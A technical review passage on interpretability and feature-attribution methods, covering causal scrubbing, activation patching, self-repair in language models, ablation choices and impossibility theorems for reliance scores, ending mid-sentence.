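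None of these rules guarantees a natural combination of activations, because the inserted value and the surrounding activations match on $C$ but may be inconsistent in every other respect.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a method for testing a whole explanation of a network at once. The researcher writes down which feature each component represents and which components feed into which. The algorithm then makes every replacement that would be harmless if the explanation were right.

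In a small example, the input is three numbers. According to the explanation, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second number, D is true if either number is above 3, and component C doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm can take A's activation from the input (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also above 3. B's activation has to come from an input whose second number is above 3, and C's can come from any input. The algorithm also makes replacements further upstream. Since only the first number should matter to A, the other two numbers that A receives can come from yet another input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, drawing donor inputs at random at each step.

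The researchers score an explanation by comparing the network's loss before and after all the replacements. On their scale, 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct labels. For a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, two versions of an explanation scored 88% and 84%. A more detailed version that combined them scored 72%, with up to 51 different inputs feeding one run. For a network that continues repeated phrases, a simple explanation scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to pass through several more routes.

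Redwood Research prefers random donors to zeros or means because the claim being tested is usually that a component's output carries no information relevant to the task. The network may still need that output to stay within its usual range, and a random donor keeps the range while removing the information. Inserting enormous numbers would test the stronger claim that the network never uses the output at all. Li and Janson object that a donor also inserts false information, but this matters less here because, if the usual claim is right, the component has no relevant information to falsify. Random donors are therefore well suited to a yes-or-no test of irrelevance, but less so to measuring how much a relevant component contributes.

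A high score does not prove that the explanation is right. If two features always occur together in the dataset, they allow the same donors, so the score is the same whichever feature the explanation says a component represents. Drawing donors separately can even improve performance. Suppose two activations each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and their sum acts mostly as noise in the later layers. The sum has a variance of 3.8 in the original network, but only 2 when the activations come from unrelated donors. The replacements reduce the noise, so the incomplete explanation scores higher than it should. Redwood Research attributes such failures to explanations that leave out a harmful correlation in the network, like the one in this example.

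### Swaps that leave the natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between natural activations produces unnatural ones for almost any shape the natural activations can have. In the simplest case, the activations of two neurons fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. The result is $c + (u_1, v_2)$, and its squared distance from the centre is

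$$u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

For $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, the swap produces a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, which is outside the disc. These points are an extreme case, but if natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random swaps land outside it.

The general theorem says that no swap can leave a set $\mathcal{M}$ exactly when

$$\mathcal{M} = I_1 \times \cdots \times I_d$$

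where $I_i$ is the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes somewhere in $\mathcal{M}$. If $\mathcal{M}$ has this form, every swap obviously stays inside. For the other direction, choose any value from each $I_i$. Start with a vector that has the chosen first value, swap in the second value from a vector that has it, and continue through all the coordinates. No step leaves $\mathcal{M}$, so $\mathcal{M}$ must contain every combination. If $\mathcal{M}$ is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it can only be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

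The theorem covers only which activations are possible, not how common they are. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9 can take any pair of values, so no swap leaves their support, but many swapped pairs would be extremely rare in real data. Whether a swap can leave the support also depends on the choice of axes. If the support is a box tilted relative to the neuron axes, swapping single neurons can produce activations outside it. If we first rotate the coordinates to line up with the box's sides, swapping single coordinates cannot.

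Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods on language models of the Llama family:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces the activation with its own reconstruction.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation after which a few coordinates should carry one variable, such as the subject's number, and swaps those coordinates between inputs.

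They used earth mover's distance to compare the modified activations with natural ones. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, it was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They add that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a direction with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ does not change what the layer computes. If later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing its size has no effect on them.

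Others produce the expected answer in a way the network never does on real inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a circuit with four inputs and three hidden units, which assigns label A if the sum of the units is positive. One of the units is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for label A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for label B. This unit outputs 0 on all four. The average A activation minus the average B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5 while the other two stay at 0, so the label changes to A entirely because of a unit that is never active on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. An analyst who saw only the label would take the change as confirmation that she had found the direction the circuit uses.

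They suggest moving such a vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors, here (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and point out that the label then no longer changes. I think this is weak evidence about the natural mechanism, because that mixture is the average of the two A vectors, never occurs naturally, and does not get label A.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a context signal to the circuit and a third label, C, which the circuit outputs when the signal is strong. With their weights, the signal must exceed 1.25 to produce C on the first natural A vector, but after the patch it only has to exceed 0.75. A test that used only signals weaker than 0.75 would not reveal the change.

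Whether such a departure matters depends on the claim. The patched circuit shows that adding this vector can change the label, but not that the circuit normally gets from B to A this way. The lending model that returned income minus spending has the same problem. Grant and colleagues give a similar example in which two activations always cancel and replacing one changes the sign of the output, though they consider exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

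To keep DAS closer to natural activations, they added a penalty to its training on a language model. A small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial network, they instead trained DAS on a modified penalty alone, which gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 after the usual training, and equally high accuracy. But they warn that smaller departures from natural activations can still activate hidden pathways.

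### Right answers from planted pathways

It is hard to test that warning in an ordinary network, because nobody knows which interventions worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint from September, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u^T x - b)$$

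where $x$ is the input to a feed-forward block, $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly larger than the highest value of $u^T x$ on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every test prompt, and the model's decisions don't change. An intervention that pushes $x$ further along $u$ activates it. Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off and check whether the answer changed back.

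The experiments included 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. An intervention succeeds if it makes the model give the other input's answer. The tests with planted pathways used two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she". The tests on unmodified models also included indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. There were four kinds of planted pathway. The first consists of new units that write directly to the output. The second drives one existing neuron and the third drives 64, often outside their natural ranges. The fourth drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

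Liu and Chen tested whether distance from natural activations identifies the successes that depend on a planted pathway. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and, in a method they call local PCA, the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones. The scores below give the probability that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

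| Pathway, model and task | Nearest neighbour | Local PCA | Downstream clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not kept in range, all models and tasks | 0.21–0.62 | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| In range, GPT-2 small, he/she | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| In range, GPT-2 small, is/are | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| In range, Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
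| In range, Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| In range, Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| In range, Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| In range, Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| In range, Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

*Scores from Liu and Chen, averaged over configurations.*

On the he/she task, both distances were below chance for every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while a larger change is often necessary through the model's own mechanism.

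Their alternative is to rerun the model with each downstream neuron clamped to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. That result is partly built into the test, because clamping a planted silent unit to its natural range switches it off, and Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success in almost the same way. Pathways that stay in range are the harder test, and clamping often did little better than chance on them. First projecting the downstream activations onto nearby natural ones helped in most cases, but no method was reliable for Qwen2.5-7B on the he/she task.

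DAS often found the planted pathways on its own. When Liu and Chen trained it on the he/she task, using models with pathways that were not kept in range, most of the effect came from the planted pathway in 81% to 100% of its successes. The training rewards any direction that produces the right answer, and the planted one was easier to use. On GPT-2 small, a penalty for unusual downstream activations reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the directions that carry the natural signal, nearly all the remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

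In models without planted pathways, the problem seemed rare. Liu and Chen counted successes in which out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical prompt's whole preference for its answer. With ordinary interventions, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. When they barred DAS from a single main direction in Pythia-6.9B, they found no such cases among 2,232 successes across the three tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, similar restrictions produced such cases in 49 of 154 and 47 of 155 successes on the is/are task, and in 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 on the he/she task. These are only candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

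The low rates cover only pathways that this count can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes from out-of-range pathways, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. So even an intervention that stays close to natural activations can produce the right answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### When later layers compensate

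When a test replaces a single feature's activation inside a network, the other activations in the same layer keep their values, but the later layers run again on the altered input. Their activations can change in ways that compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters in two ways, using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and rerun the rest of the model. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also break later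 ones.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than it had in the intact model. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score in the original run. If removing it makes a later attention layer add an extra 1.5 and the feed-forward layers subtract 0.5 less, the score falls by only 1 instead of 3.

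McGrath and colleagues call this partial compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They describe their individual examples as largely anecdotal, but the gap between direct and total effects appeared across the whole dataset. They trained the model without dropout, so its training did not prepare it for missing parts. Finding compensation in such a model weakens Li and Janson's argument that backup routes are unlikely because they would waste capacity.

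We could prevent compensation by freezing the later layers at their original activations. But those activations were computed from the component's original value and may be inconsistent with its replacement, so the test would again create an unnatural combination. It would also miss any effect the component normally has through those layers.

Newer experiments have had trouble separating self-repair from other explanations. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activation at the line break after the answer with its mean, in one layer at a time, and this only partly disrupted the reported confidence. They suggest that other layers may already carry the same information, or that other routes may compensate only after the replacement. Comparing the later layers' contributions before and after the replacement, as McGrath and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations. Liu and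 Chen note that clamping neurons can trigger compensation too, so their estimate of how much an answer depends on out-of-range activity may be wrong for the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Zero and mean ablation for circuits and latents

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* studies circuits in five models on six tasks. For each prompt, it selects the top 10% of components, ranked by the estimated effect of replacing their activations with those from a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half its prompts. The study then zeroes the whole circuit and compares the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and composition.

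Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across prompts but not specific to their task. With one of the two selection methods, a task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a prompt.

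The researchers' conclusions about the lack of specificity still held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Zeroing could have caused that lack of specificity, because it also removes each component's constant output, which every task may need. For the registers that Parodi and colleagues tested, however, switching from zeroing to mean ablation removed almost the whole effect. In the circuit experiments, the results also depended heavily on the selection method. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared only 23% of their combined heads and blocks, while one of the methods produced circuits for different tasks that shared 56%.

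Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend drawing modest conclusions from ablation experiments, because ablating a circuit establishes an effect only "for the chosen ablation" and other circuits may explain the behaviour equally well.

For latents of a sparse autoencoder, we can calculate how the choice between zero and the mean affects the result. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define the attribution of an intervention as its average effect on the output to first order, that is, with the output treated as locally linear. Let $g = d_j^T \nabla F(h)$ be the sensitivity of the output $F$ to latent $j$, and let $\mu$ be the latent's mean. For a latent at a single word position, their definition gives

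$$\text{zero:}\quad -\mathbb{E}[z_j g] = -\mu\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \mathrm{Cov}(z_j, g)$$

$$\text{mean:}\quad \mathbb{E}[(\mu - z_j)g] = -\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, g)$$

If the sensitivity is the same on every input, the covariance is zero, and mean ablation gives an attribution of 0 however large the sensitivity is. Suppose a latent has strength 5 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5, and the sensitivity $g$ is 0.2 on every prompt. Zero ablation lowers the output by 1 on the active prompts, or 0.1 on average. Mean ablation lowers it by 0.9 on those prompts and raises it by 0.1 on the rest, which averages to 0. The two rules give nearly the same result if the squared changes are averaged instead, with 0.10 for zero ablation and 0.09 for mean ablation.

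The example also shows that zero can be a more natural value for a latent than its mean. The latent is zero on most prompts and never takes its mean value of 0.5. For most raw activations, zero has no special meaning.

Guo and colleagues prove that natural activations alone cannot determine an attribution if the average change points outside the directions in which those activations vary. Let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to all the differences between natural activations, and let $x_1$ be one of those activations. The function

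$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^T(x - x_1)$$

equals $F$ on every natural activation, because the added term is zero there. But if the average change is $\bar{u}$, the attribution shifts by $\bar{u}^T\zeta$, which can be any number. The model that read two exact copies had the same problem. For a network with known weights, the gradient gives the missing information.

Researchers often choose latents by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour, and then ablate them. Guo and colleagues tested how well this works on four pairs of language model and autoencoder. When ablating a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression of the output on the latent predicted it correctly in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that the regression uses only the last word position, so it predicts no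 change for a latent that is active only at earlier positions.

On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked the latents with software based on Du and colleagues' measure of feature importance, which accounts for correlations between features. Setting the top latent to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much as zeroing the top latent did. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the mismatch between rank and effect but isn't evidence of how common that mismatch is.

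## Why neither test gives the only amount of reliance

More data would settle some disagreements between reliance scores. Others would remain even if the analyst knew the model and the distribution of its features exactly, because people want a reliance score to meet three conditions that no score can meet together:

- A: An unused feature scores zero.
- B: Models that give the same output on every input in the support get the same scores.
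- C: If the output varies over the data, at least one feature scores above zero.

A developer who wants to know whether the code reads a feature needs A. Someone who cares only about how a model treats real applicants will want B, since two models that agree on every applicant treat them all alike. C asks only that some feature get credit when the output varies. (Shapley values can be negative, so for them C means a value other than zero.)

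The conflict appears when we compare the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies whose shared value varies.

1. $f$ ignores $x_2$, so by A, $x_2$ scores 0 for $f$.
2. $g$ ignores $x_1$, so by A, $x_1$ scores 0 for $g$.
3. $f$ and $g$ agree on the support, so by B, $x_1$ scores 0 for $f$ as well.
4. Both features now score 0 for $f$, but the output of $f$ varies, which contradicts C.

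Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, prove nearly the same result, also using duplicate features and two models that each read one of them. Instead of B, they require a model that predicts the outcome perfectly to have the same scores as the data, so any two perfect models must have the same scores. The version above needs no separate score for the data and covers models that predict badly.

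The contradiction depends on inputs that cannot occur. If every combination of values were possible, two models that agreed on the support would be the same function, and B would rule out nothing. But nearly the same problem arises when every combination is possible and the features are near copies. For standard normal features with a correlation of 0.99, the outputs of $f$ and $g$ differ by only 0.02 in mean square. Mean replacement still gives $x_1$ a score of 1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$, so a small change in the outputs moves the whole score from one feature to the other.

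### What each score gives up

The table shows the scores when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies with mean 0, variance 1 and shared value $x$. Each cell gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$, in that order.

| Score | Model $f = x_1$ | Model $g = x_2$ | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement, one feature | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | B |
| Conditional replacement, one feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | C |
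| Marginal Shapley value | $x$, 0 | 0, $x$ | B |
| Conditional Shapley value | $x/2$, $x/2$ | $x/2$, $x/2$ | A |

Forcing one feature at a time can violate C as well. For the model that returned the larger of two binary copies, replacing either feature with zero gave a score of 0, although a different constant would have given a positive score. No constant works for a model that returns the median of three features that are exact copies. Overwriting one feature with any number leaves the other two equal, so the median is still their shared value. Every forced replacement of a single feature therefore scores 0, and so does conditional replacement. Engineers combine redundant sensors this way so that no single failure changes the output. But overwriting two of the three features with the same constant fixes the output at that constant.

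*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) discusses shuffling the outcomes instead of a feature. This has the same effect as shuffling all the features together, so every feature, even one the model ignores, gets the importance of the whole group. This score satisfies B because it depends only on the model's outputs on real inputs, but it violates A.

Marginal contribution importance, a score from Catav and colleagues, is the largest rise in value that a feature brings when added to any set of other features. If the value of a set is how well it predicts the output, each exact copy of a feature gets full credit, whichever one the model reads. Harel and colleagues show another problem, which is that the average of the scores for individuals can differ from the score for the population. Suppose that for one person, the first feature alone is worth 0, the second alone is worth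 1, and both together are worth 2. For another person, each feature alone is worth 1, and so are both together. The first feature's score is 1 for each person. If we average the values over the two people before computing the score, the first feature alone is worth 0.5, the second alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 1.5, so the first feature's score is only 0.5.

### Conditional replacement is a family of rules

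The score from conditional replacement can also vary with the set of features the analyst conditions on. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) defines a loss-based score for any such set $G$. The replacement for $X_j$ is drawn from $P(X_j \mid X_G)$, independently of the outcome and the remaining features given $X_G$. The two extremes are marginal replacement, where $G$ is empty, and full conditional replacement, where $G$ contains all the other features.

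Suppose $x_1$ has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with $x_2$ and 0.5 with $x_3$. The correlation between $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 0.45, and all three are jointly normal. Given both of the others, the variance left in $x_1$ is

$$1 - \frac{0.9^2 + 0.5^2 - 2(0.9)(0.5)(0.45)}{1 - 0.45^2} \approx 0.179$$

If the model contains $x_1$ only as a linear term with weight 1, the output-based score is twice the variance left:

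| Conditioning set | Variance of $x_1$ left | Score $D_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0.179 | 0.357 |

All four scores are correct for the same model and data. In a model with 13 features, each feature has 4,096 possible conditioning sets of the other features, and a set can also include variables that the model does not read.

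König and colleagues prove that an unused feature scores zero for every $G$, so the whole family satisfies A. The choice of $G$ determines whether B or C holds. Suppose $f = x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies with variance 1. When $G$ is empty, $x_1$ has an output-based score of 2, which violates B. Adding $x_2$ to $G$ lowers the score to 0, which violates C.

One of their simulations conditions on a variable $C$ that was missing during training. The outcome is $x_1 + x_2 + C$ plus noise, and $x_3$ is a noisy measurement of $C$. The regression gave $x_3$ a weight of 0.67 because it stood in for $C$. When they conditioned on $C$, the loss-based score of $x_3$ fell to zero, correctly indicating that $x_3$ helped only through $C$. The output-based score would not be zero, because the model still responds to the noise in $x_3$, even though that noise carries no information about the outcome.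 The noise has variance 0.25, so replacing it changes the output by $2 \times 0.67^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.22$ in mean square.

### The claims to uniqueness

Li and Janson say their optimal constant uniquely answers the question of what the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without the component is. They take "without" to mean that the replacement carries no information about the input. If the question is instead how well the model could do by reconstructing the missing value from the rest, the conditional mean is allowed and the constant is no longer best. Even under their restriction, only the score is unique, since every constant is optimal for the median of three copies.

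Janzing and colleagues define reliance as the effect of setting an input to a program, which makes marginal replacement the only correct rule. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead considers setting the real quantities, so that a change in one can affect the others. Suppose income causes spending, and both are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. If the model outputs spending, setting income to $x_1$ moves the expected output to $\rho x_1$, and income gets a causal Shapley value of $\rho x_1/2$. If the model uses only income, setting spending changes nothing, so spending gets 0. When the two features share a common cause and neither affects the other, the causal values equal the marginal ones. When each feature influences the other, they equal the conditional ones. Defining reliance as the effect of setting a feature therefore leads to marginal replacement in general only if the program's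 input is set, rather than the real quantity.

Shapley's theorem also begins after the choice of replacement. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) lists the four axioms that determine the values:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total.
- Symmetry: features with equal contributions to every set get equal credit.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
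- Linearity: the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of their credits.

For a given value function $v$, only one division satisfies all four axioms. But the theorem does not specify which $v$ to use, and the dummy axiom applies to $v$ rather than to the model. For example, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a linear model for diabetes that ignores 7 of its 10 variables. Under conditional replacement, all 7 could still get credit.

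*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes further axioms for the value function. They lead to a unique function that depends on both the model and the density of the data. The choice of value function then depends on which axioms one accepts, and someone auditing a formula could reasonably reject any axiom that lets the data density affect the score. The three conditions also conflict under every value function. If the credits add up to the output minus its average, C holds automatically, so with exact copies the Shapley values must violate A or B.

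### What one number reveals about a single input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a different kind of limit, which applies to scores that are both complete and linear. A score is complete if its values for an input's features add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference data. It is linear if, in a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values are not linear, since for the model $f = x_1$ they give credit to a correlated $x_2$. Single-feature tests are generally not complete.

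Suppose a rejected applicant sees only the attribution for her income and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her credit score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any two ways the score could respond near her income, no decision rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. The rule's worst-case chances of recognizing each response add up to at most 1.

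The proof is easiest to follow for a model that depends on one feature. The attribution is then

$$\phi_j = f(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f(X_j)]$$

The function's values near $x_j$ determine the first term, but the second depends mostly on its values elsewhere. Let the reference data be uniform between −1 and 1, let $x_j = 0$, and let $f(x) = x$ within 0.2 of zero. If $f(x) = x$ everywhere, the attribution is 0. If $f$ instead averages −1.25 over the rest of the range, its overall average is −1 and the attribution is 1, although the slope at the applicant's income is the same. The attribution is also 0 for $f(x) = -x$, which has the opposite slope. The general theorem requires reference data outside the small region and a class of models flexible enough to include such functions, as neural networks usually are.

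Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since a theorem about the worst case might matter little for trained models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature was better, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. They also cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

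These results do not favour marginal or conditional replacement, and they hold even for a model with one feature, where the two rules are identical. They limit only what a reader can infer from a published attribution with no other information. An auditor who can run the model can vary the income and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, for a ten-feature model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% response to a 5% change with over 90% probability and no false alarms.

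### Equally accurate models

So far the model has stayed fixed while the score changed. Reliance can also vary because another model, just as accurate, uses different features. Fisher and colleagues measure this variation with model class reliance. They start from a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a class of candidate models $\mathcal{F}$, and collect every candidate that predicts almost as well:

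$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \left\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}[L(f)] \leq \mathbb{E}[L(f_{\text{ref}})] + \epsilon\right\}$$

A Rashomon set is a set of models that predict about equally well. It is named after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

When two features are exact copies, the models $a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$ make the same predictions but have very different marginal scores. A score that satisfies B removes this variation, but not the variation among equally accurate models that make different predictions. For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent features with variance 1. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ then have the same mean squared error, but the first feature scores 2 for the model $x_1$ and 0 for the model $x_2$, under both marginal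 and conditional replacement.

Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because they could not inspect it, they fitted many models to its published scores. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the main factors in the scores. To conclude this, they had to assume that at least one of their accurate models relied on those features as much as COMPAS does.

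The range can change a lot with the sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 rows 500 times, and the number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand. Reliance on one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that a good model need not rely on it, and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that every good model must. They propose averaging the distribution of scores over many resamples. Their method accepts any importance score, so the analyst still has to choose the replacement rule. To connect the result to the true process, they assume that models close to the truth in loss are also close in importance. Exact copies violate this assumption under marginal replacement, since all the models have the same loss but very different scores.

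Retraining alone can reverse a ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their central argument is that if income ranks above spending in one good model and below it in another, no single ranking without ties can match both. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so a bank that uses one of those models still needs that model's own score. The preprint also misstates Bilodeau and colleagues' result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem concerns what a user can infer from such scores.

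### Is one question the right one?

One could object that reliance is properly causal, meaning that a program relies on an input if changing the input changes the output. On this view B is unreasonable, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different programs even if they agree on all the data. This objection is strong for an auditor of one fixed program, since it would be odd to tell her that the formula $f = x_1$ does not rely on $x_1$.

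But even after rejecting B, she can get different amounts depending on which replacement value she chooses and how many features she changes at once. For $x_1 + x_2$ with means of 3 and variances of 1, replacing a feature with zero gave a score of 10, and replacing it with its mean gave 1. For the median of three copies, changing one copy at a time detects no reliance.

The opposite objection is that a model in use receives only inputs from its support, so its behaviour elsewhere is irrelevant. That would justify B, as long as the correlations last and nobody enters a value incorrectly. We would still have to choose between A and C, and therefore between single-feature conditional tests and conditional Shapley values.

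Like Chen and colleagues, Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, makes the choice of rule depend on the purpose of the explanation. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Suitable test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if one entry changes and the rest stay the same? | Force the values that the fault or edit would produce | How much the feature matters on ordinary inputs |
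| What does the feature add to the others? | Conditional replacement given all the others, scored by loss | Whether the formula reads a redundant feature |
| Does the feature act as a proxy? | Compare its scores with and without the protected attribute in the conditioning set | Whether using the feature is objectionable |
| Can the model do without a component? | Best constant for the component, alone and together with possible backups | Whether the intact model normally uses the component |

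A simulation by König and colleagues shows how the proxy test works. Think of $x_1$ as membership of a protected group, $x_2$ as a qualification that a bank may consider, $x_3$ as income and $x_4$ as neighbourhood. Group membership affects the neighbourhood directly, and affects income only through the qualification. The fitted regression gave income and neighbourhood weights of about 1 and the other two about 0. Group membership therefore scores zero under every single-feature rule. For weights of exactly 1, their settings imply these loss-based scores:

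| Conditioning set | Income | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4.18 | 4 |
| Group | 2.18 | 2 |
| Qualification | 0.18 | 3 |
| Qualification and group | 0.18 | 2 |

Adding the group to an empty set lowers the scores for both income and neighbourhood, so both features carry information about the group. Once the qualification is in the set, adding the group leaves the income score at 0.18 but lowers the neighbourhood score from 3 to 2. The neighbourhood therefore carries information about the group that the qualification does not account for.

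The best constant is a better replacement than zero or the mean for testing whether a component is necessary, because it minimizes spoofing. If performance drops even with the best constant, the model needs the component's information, unless it could recover that information from elsewhere.

A component can also be unnecessary on one input for different reasons, which Oh separates by testing the feature in and out of context. If both inputs to a logical OR are 1, removing the first changes nothing because the second still gives a 1. If the inputs to a logical AND are 1 and 0, removing the first changes nothing because the output was already 0. Oh calls the feature redundant in the OR and gated in the AND, and distinguishes the two cases by also measuring what the remaining features achieve alone. They reproduce the feature's effect in the OR but not in the AND. On real data, 45% to 57% of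 feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels.

Comparing two scores can help us learn mainly about the data. König and colleagues prove that if adding variables to the conditioning set changes the score, the feature depends on those variables, given the ones already in the set. A gap between the marginal and conditional scores therefore shows that the feature is related to the other features, but it doesn't show that the model uses those features or extrapolates badly.

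Equal scores do not show that a feature is independent of the others, because an unused feature scores 0 under both rules. The marginal score can also be smaller than the conditional score. For example, let $x_2$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $x_1$ be 0 when $x_2 = 0$ and have mean 0 and variance 2 when $x_2 = 1$, and let the model return $x_1 x_2$. The output depends on $x_1$ only when $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ has variance 2, compared with 1 overall. The marginal score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 1) = 1.5$ and the conditional score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 2) = 2$.

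Naming the method is not enough for readers to interpret a score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, lists Frye and colleagues among the sources for the marginal version, although they argue for the conditional one. A report of reliance should state:

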